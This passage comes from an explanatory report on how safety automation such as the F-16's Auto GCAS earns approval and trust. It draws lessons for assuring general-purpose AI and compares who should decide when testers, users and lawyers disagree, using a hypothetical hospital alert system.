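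The engineers could then treat those 1.5 seconds as the limit on the combined error from the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path. If these errors could make the system's estimate of the last safe moment wrong by up to 1.2 seconds, the system could start each recovery 1.2 seconds early, which would be safe and still acceptable to pilots. If the errors could reach 2 seconds, no starting time would satisfy both the pilots and the safety engineers. A better map or sensor could resolve that conflict, but the engineers couldn't have known how much better it had to be until flight tests measured what pilots would accept.

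Requiring the pilot to approve each recovery would have created an unsolvable conflict, because an unconscious pilot cannot approve anything and asking a conscious one early enough to get an answer would often have been a nuisance. Pilots can instead switch the system off in advance. Pilots at first insisted on final authority over the aircraft, so the test team let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots then changed that attitude.

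### How it won approval and trust

Accident statistics did much to get Auto GCAS approved. Niedober and colleagues report that in 2003 the defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The Defense Safety Oversight Council then found that the rate of ground collisions had not fallen despite numerous warning systems, and that fighter units could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. It provided $2.5 million to start a new development programme. NLR attributes the technology's eventual acceptance to cost savings. Flight tests ran from 2008 to 2010. Operational testing ended in summer 2014, and the Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s that autumn.

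The engineers and test pilots largely agreed on how much the system should do by itself. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers to choose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, on a ten-level scale. Eighty per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did to the person. Sixty-five per cent of the pilots also chose level 7, but the pilots had all worked on the system, so they were more likely than other pilots to favour it.

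*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it recovered the aircraft the way they had learned in training. Two arrows on their display moved together as a recovery approached, so the recovery did not surprise them.

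Ordinary pilots took longer to convince. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018:

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

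The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. So the system had passed its tests and won approval before many of its users trusted it.

Stories of rescued pilots did much to change this, especially a video of the system saving a student. Pilots also experienced the recovery by triggering it themselves in training. When a new kind of nuisance appeared in the second year, the engineers worked on a fix. The rise in trust may look larger than it was, because fewer pilots took part each year and those who disliked the system may have dropped out.

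Very high trust can also be poorly calibrated. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them might fly more recklessly, perhaps using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. A persuasive video of a rescue shows only that the system worked once.

The evidence that the system saves lives is stronger. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Lyons and colleagues describe the design target as preventing up to 98 per cent of past accidents, so the laboratory's figure may not be a measured success rate.

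Other forces are now adopting it. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets (Aviation Week, 2026), and Israel is buying it for its F-16s for tens of millions of dollars (Walla, *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, 2026).

### What general-purpose AI lacks

Auto GCAS is designed only to stop an aircraft hitting the ground, and an engineer, a pilot and a lawyer would all agree that hitting the ground is a failure. A general-purpose language model does thousands of different tasks. If it omits a minor allergy from a summary of a patient's notes, a lawyer might call the summary negligent even if a doctor might call it useful.

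The designers of Auto GCAS could also use a map and the aircraft's known performance to calculate when the system should act, but nobody has a similar calculation for when a chatbot should stop agreeing with a distressed user. Engineers can still test the chatbot's answers, but they first have to agree on what a good answer is.

Approval was easier because Auto GCAS acts rarely, and only when doing nothing would probably destroy the aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a proposal sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses this argument for approving the system on civilian aircraft. The proposal would allow a small chance that the system causes a crash, because it would prevent many more. A chatbot answers questions all day, and giving no answer would usually do little harm, so a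 reviewer can seldom excuse its mistakes in this way.

LeClair and colleagues also limit their proposal to single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The collision-avoidance system would have to act through a separate autopilot, which would limit how violently a faulty command could move the aircraft. Civilian autopilots generally pull less than 2g, so they would need to start a recovery earlier than a fighter does, which pilots might find a nuisance. Early flight tests suggest that letting the system choose among several escape routes reduces this problem. But the tests involved only 61.3 hours of flying and exposed critical deficiencies in the experimental software.

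The Air Force already knew how many pilots were dying without Auto GCAS, so it had a clear record to compare the system against. A hospital may not know how many errors its doctors make when they summarise notes by hand, so it cannot easily tell whether an AI makes fewer. Pilots also had years to get used to much the same system, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot several times in that period.

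Developers can still copy parts of the approach by giving a general-purpose model a narrower job or a narrow safeguard. For example, a software company could add a guard that blocks its coding agent from running any command to delete a customer database. Engineers can test whether the guard recognises such commands, and auditters can check that it is switched on. The company could also measure how many mistaken blocks its developers will tolerate before they turn the guard off, as the Air Force measured what pilots would accept. The three groups might well agree about the guard, but that would not show whether the agent writes good code. Giving the agent no more authority than its safeguards can support would also fit Bosch and colleagues' alignment hypothesis.

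### An assurance case for an office assistant

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) attempt something close to an assurance case for a general-purpose product. They argue that auditors who review documents periodically cannot keep up with AI agents, which act quickly, behave unpredictably and may exist only briefly. Their solution borrows from cybersecurity, where software continuously checks whether protections are working.

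TAIP breaks each rule into claims and links every claim to a control, such as a limit on which files an assistant can open. It records evidence from monitoring tools as a success or failure of the control, and combines these results into a verdict on each claim, the whole system and the organisation. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it loses its support straight away, whereas a paper file might go uncorrected until the next audit.

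Lupo and colleagues demonstrated TAIP by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. They also devised a benchmark for judging assurance frameworks and used it to compare 13 existing ones. They found that these frameworks relied too much on documents and lacked the necessary automation. They rated TAIP Level 4, or "posture-ready", on the same benchmark.

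The rating is weak evidence that TAIP works, because TAIP's designers wrote the test and used it to rate their own framework. It also concerns the framework's structure, so it doesn't show whether an independent engineer, an office worker and an auditor would each accept the case for Copilot.

Continuous checks should help with one of Haddon-Cave's complaints, that safety cases sit on a shelf while the system changes. They help less when authors look only for evidence that a system is safe. The Nimrod could have passed every automatic check if nobody had thought to include one for fuel near hot pipes. The users' branch is also hard to automate. Logs can show how often office workers edit Copilot's drafts, but an employer would still need a seeded-error test to find out whether workers catch its mistakes.

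## Who should decide when the groups disagree?

If a better design or more evidence doesn't resolve a disagreement between evaluators, users and compliance reviewers, someone has to make the final decision. An organisation can give that decision to the users, to one official or to independent validators. It can also set in advance the order in which the three groups' criteria apply.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a system | On what evidence | Who answers for the result |
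|---|---|---|---|
| Users hold a gate | The people who will work with it, or an official acting on their verdict | Field trials and users' confidence | Hard to say, because many users share the choice |
| One authorising official | That official | Everything, weighed together | That official |
| Independent validators | The validators, if the organisation gives them that power | Their own analysis of the design and of results in use | The managers who use the system; the validators answer for their review |
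| Ordered criteria | Lawyers, then testers, then users | Legal review, a test threshold, then users' choice | Whoever set the limit that proved wrong |

### A warning tool that nurses ignore

Suppose a hospital tries software that monitors patients' pulse and breathing and alerts a nurse when one seems to be getting worse. The software has passed its tests, and the lawyers have approved it. In a three-month trial it raises 400 alerts, each about a different patient, and the nurses act on 40. The supplier wants to install it on every ward, but the nurses want it removed.

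The patients' records would explain much of this dispute. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients did get worse, so one alert in four was right, as the tests had predicted, but the nurses had already called a doctor about 70 of those 100. Then only 30 alerts, or 7.5 per cent, were useful to the nurses, who acted on 6 of them.

If checking an alert takes five minutes, checking all 400 would take about 33 hours, or a little over an hour for each useful warning. That is probably a good use of time if it saves lives. The nurses are right that most alerts are useless, but 24 patients missed a warning that could have helped them. Nobody knows this during the dispute because nobody has compared the alerts with the records, and the choice of arrangement affects whether anyone will make that comparison.

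### Users hold the gate

Plummer wants Congress to require an "operator trust assessment" before a military AI system enters production or operational use. Operators would assess the system early in its development and again as it changed. The Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer would become a joint "trust arbiter", report directly to the secretary, and have authority to settle conflicts between technical, legal and operational ideas of trust. Military units would get the money and freedom to adapt AI in the field and tell suppliers directly what was wrong with it.

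It is unclear how much power this would give operators. Plummer calls their trust the "decisive standard", but also wants the assessment weighed against other criteria, such as cybersecurity. Operators would supply evidence, but the arbiter, an official, would decide whether to hold back a programme they lacked confidence in.

Congress has adopted only fragments of this plan. The defence authorization act for 2026 became law about six weeks after Plummer's article. Its section 1533 puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team that has until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The defence department must assess its major AI systems against the framework by January 2028. The team must also design a process for approving uses of AI. That process could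 become a gate, but the section does not specify who would control it, and it does not give the officer power to overrule the other groups.

The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. The team may add other elements, but it doesn't have to include operators' trust. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, yet section 1533 doesn't require anyone to ask them whether they trust it. Plummer's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still included the section in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

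Field testing got a smaller boost. The 2026 act set up an initiative for Special Operations Command to test and buy new technology, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*. This resembles Plummer's proposal but covers only one command. New powers alone may also achieve little. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has.

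Congress had not finished the 2027 defense authorization act by mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with the one a Senate committee had approved. A May subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require new rules on operators' training and their ability to intervene. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee would have the operational test office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Neither proposal appears to make operators' trust a condition of approval.

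Congress may have been wise not to make users' trust a condition of approval, because users can trust a system too much or too little. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system and would probably have approved it. Auto GCAS stops jets from hitting the ground, but some F-16 units at first flew with it switched off. Requiring users' trust at that point might have kept out a system that has since saved lives.

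Plummer could reply that he wants repeated assessments, which would give opinions time to change, and that some of his questions concern things operators can observe. Operators can tell whether a system works with a poor radio link, or whether they need an engineer to connect it to their equipment, but they usually can't tell whether it fails once in 1,000 uses or once in 10,000. Users therefore have a good claim to stop a system that is hard to use, but their approval shouldn't be enough to clear it for use.

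If the nurses had the final decision, they would reject the hospital's software. Under Plummer's version, they would also tell the supplier that most alerts concern patients a doctor is already seeing. The supplier could turn off those alerts and resubmit the software. With a simple yes-or-no vote, the hospital would lose the useful alerts as well as the useless ones.

### One official weighs everything

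An official who sees all the evidence can make trade-offs that the separate groups can't, such as accepting a slightly higher error rate for software that nurses will use. The official can also approve a system in stages. Tate describes fielding an autonomous system as a series of decisions, each needing its own argument that the system is ready for the next step.

Having one official also makes it clear whom to blame. Responsibility for cybersecurity is spread across several offices, and the House subcommittee's draft would have the defense secretary identify a "single accountable official" for the security of the department's networks.

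But the official may also be responsible for delivering the system on time. The same draft would require the chief digital and AI officer to set up a process for getting new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The officer would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy them, and report progress to Congress every year. The draft keeps the existing testing rules but requires no similar measure of whether staff use the systems well. The officer would therefore have a reason to resolve doubts in favour of speed.

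Defenders of this arrangement can point out that delay harms people too, and that someone has to compare that harm with the risk of going ahead, which validators who worry only about errors won't do. An organisation can make it harder for the official to give in to schedule pressure by requiring written reasons for overruling any group, though these help only if somebody with power over the official reads them. It can also avoid tying the official's bonus to the launch date.

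At the hospital, the decision might fall to the medical director, who has a good test report, a complete legal file and a report that nurses ignored nine alerts in ten. If the hospital has already announced the launch, the director may order nurses to answer every alert. A more careful director would ask why nurses ignore the alerts, have someone check the records and approve the software once the supplier had fixed it. Leaving the decision to the medical director could lead to either result, depending on who had the job.

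### Independent validators

Banks use statistical models for lending and other decisions, and can lose a lot of money if a model is wrong, so many have people outside the development team check their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this work (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to judge it fairly and have enough standing in the bank for people to act on their findings. Banks normally validate a model before its first use. Afterwards, they compare its outputs with actual outcomes and watch for signs that it is getting worse. These principles also apply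 to models a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance lets each bank decide whether validators can block a model or only argue against it. It is also unenforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers models that predict loan defaults, for example, but excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents.

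Managers often complain that validators may lose their reputation if they approve a bad model but lose nothing if they hold up a good one for six months. The guidance reduces this problem by matching the depth of the review to the stakes. If the business need is urgent, a bank can also use a model before validation is complete, as long as it takes account of the model's limits, tells the people involved about those limits, and restricts or closely monitors the model's use. This answers much of the complaint, but managers who want a model quickly can describe almost any need as urgent.

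Validators at the hospital could do the same, leaving the warning software running on two wards while they investigated. Of the possible decision-makers, they would be the most likely to check the patients' records, because comparing predictions with outcomes is part of their job. But if they checked only how many alerts were right, they would find that one in four was, as in the tests, and might side with the supplier. They would also need to check how many alerts gave the nurses new information.

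An organisation could also let its validators publish their findings but not block a system. Publication can still put pressure on decision-makers, because customers, investors and lawmakers may read the findings. One former official thought the Pentagon's test office got much of its influence this way.

If outside validators had a veto, companies that let them in voluntarily might show them less. But without a veto, validators depend on other people to act on what they publish. If the hospital's validators could only publish, they could report that 30 alerts in 400 were useful, and the medical director could still install the software unchanged on every ward.

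### Law first, then tests, then users

When the criteria are applied in order, each group answers a different question. Lawyers first rule out systems the organisation is not allowed to use. Testers then reject any that fall below a fixed minimum, and users choose freely among the rest or keep their old way of working.

This order protects people who have no say in the choice, such as patients and bystanders, because users can't override a legal limit or a safety threshold. For example, the Senate committee's bill would set a clear limit by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however well the AI performed in tests.

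Putting the law first works only if the law rules out the right things. Liang reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon make "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The legal test alone would not have settled their disagreement over these uses.

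A fixed order also can't trade a small breach for a large gain. Suppose the hospital requires warning software to detect at least 80 per cent of patients who get worse, and compares two products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients detected | 79% | 90% |
| Alerts that nurses act on | 60% | 20% |
| Patients who get help through the software | 47% | 18% |

The last row assumes that nurses are as likely to act on a false alert as on a correct one. Product A would help more than twice as many patients, but the hospital would have to reject it for missing the minimum by one percentage point.

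Someone who favours a fixed order can reply that lowering a minimum by one point for a good product will soon lead to lowering it by two for another, since every supplier will promise a large gain. This is a good reason to keep limits firm and to have few of them. The hospital in this example should have set its minimum for the share of patients who get help, which is what it cares about, instead of the share the software detects.

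A named official could also grant temporary exceptions in writing, much as the deputy defense secretary can waive most of the Pentagon's rules for approving autonomous weapons.

Ordered criteria would settle the nurses' dispute fastest. The software has passed its legal review and its tests, so each ward can decide whether to use it. A night ward with few staff might keep it while the others switch it off. But nobody would have to find out why most nurses had rejected it, or learn about the 24 patients who missed a useful warning. The hospital could fix this by having an independent person investigate whenever users abandon a tool that has passed its other checks. Reading the 400 patients' records at ten minutes each would take one person less than two weeks.
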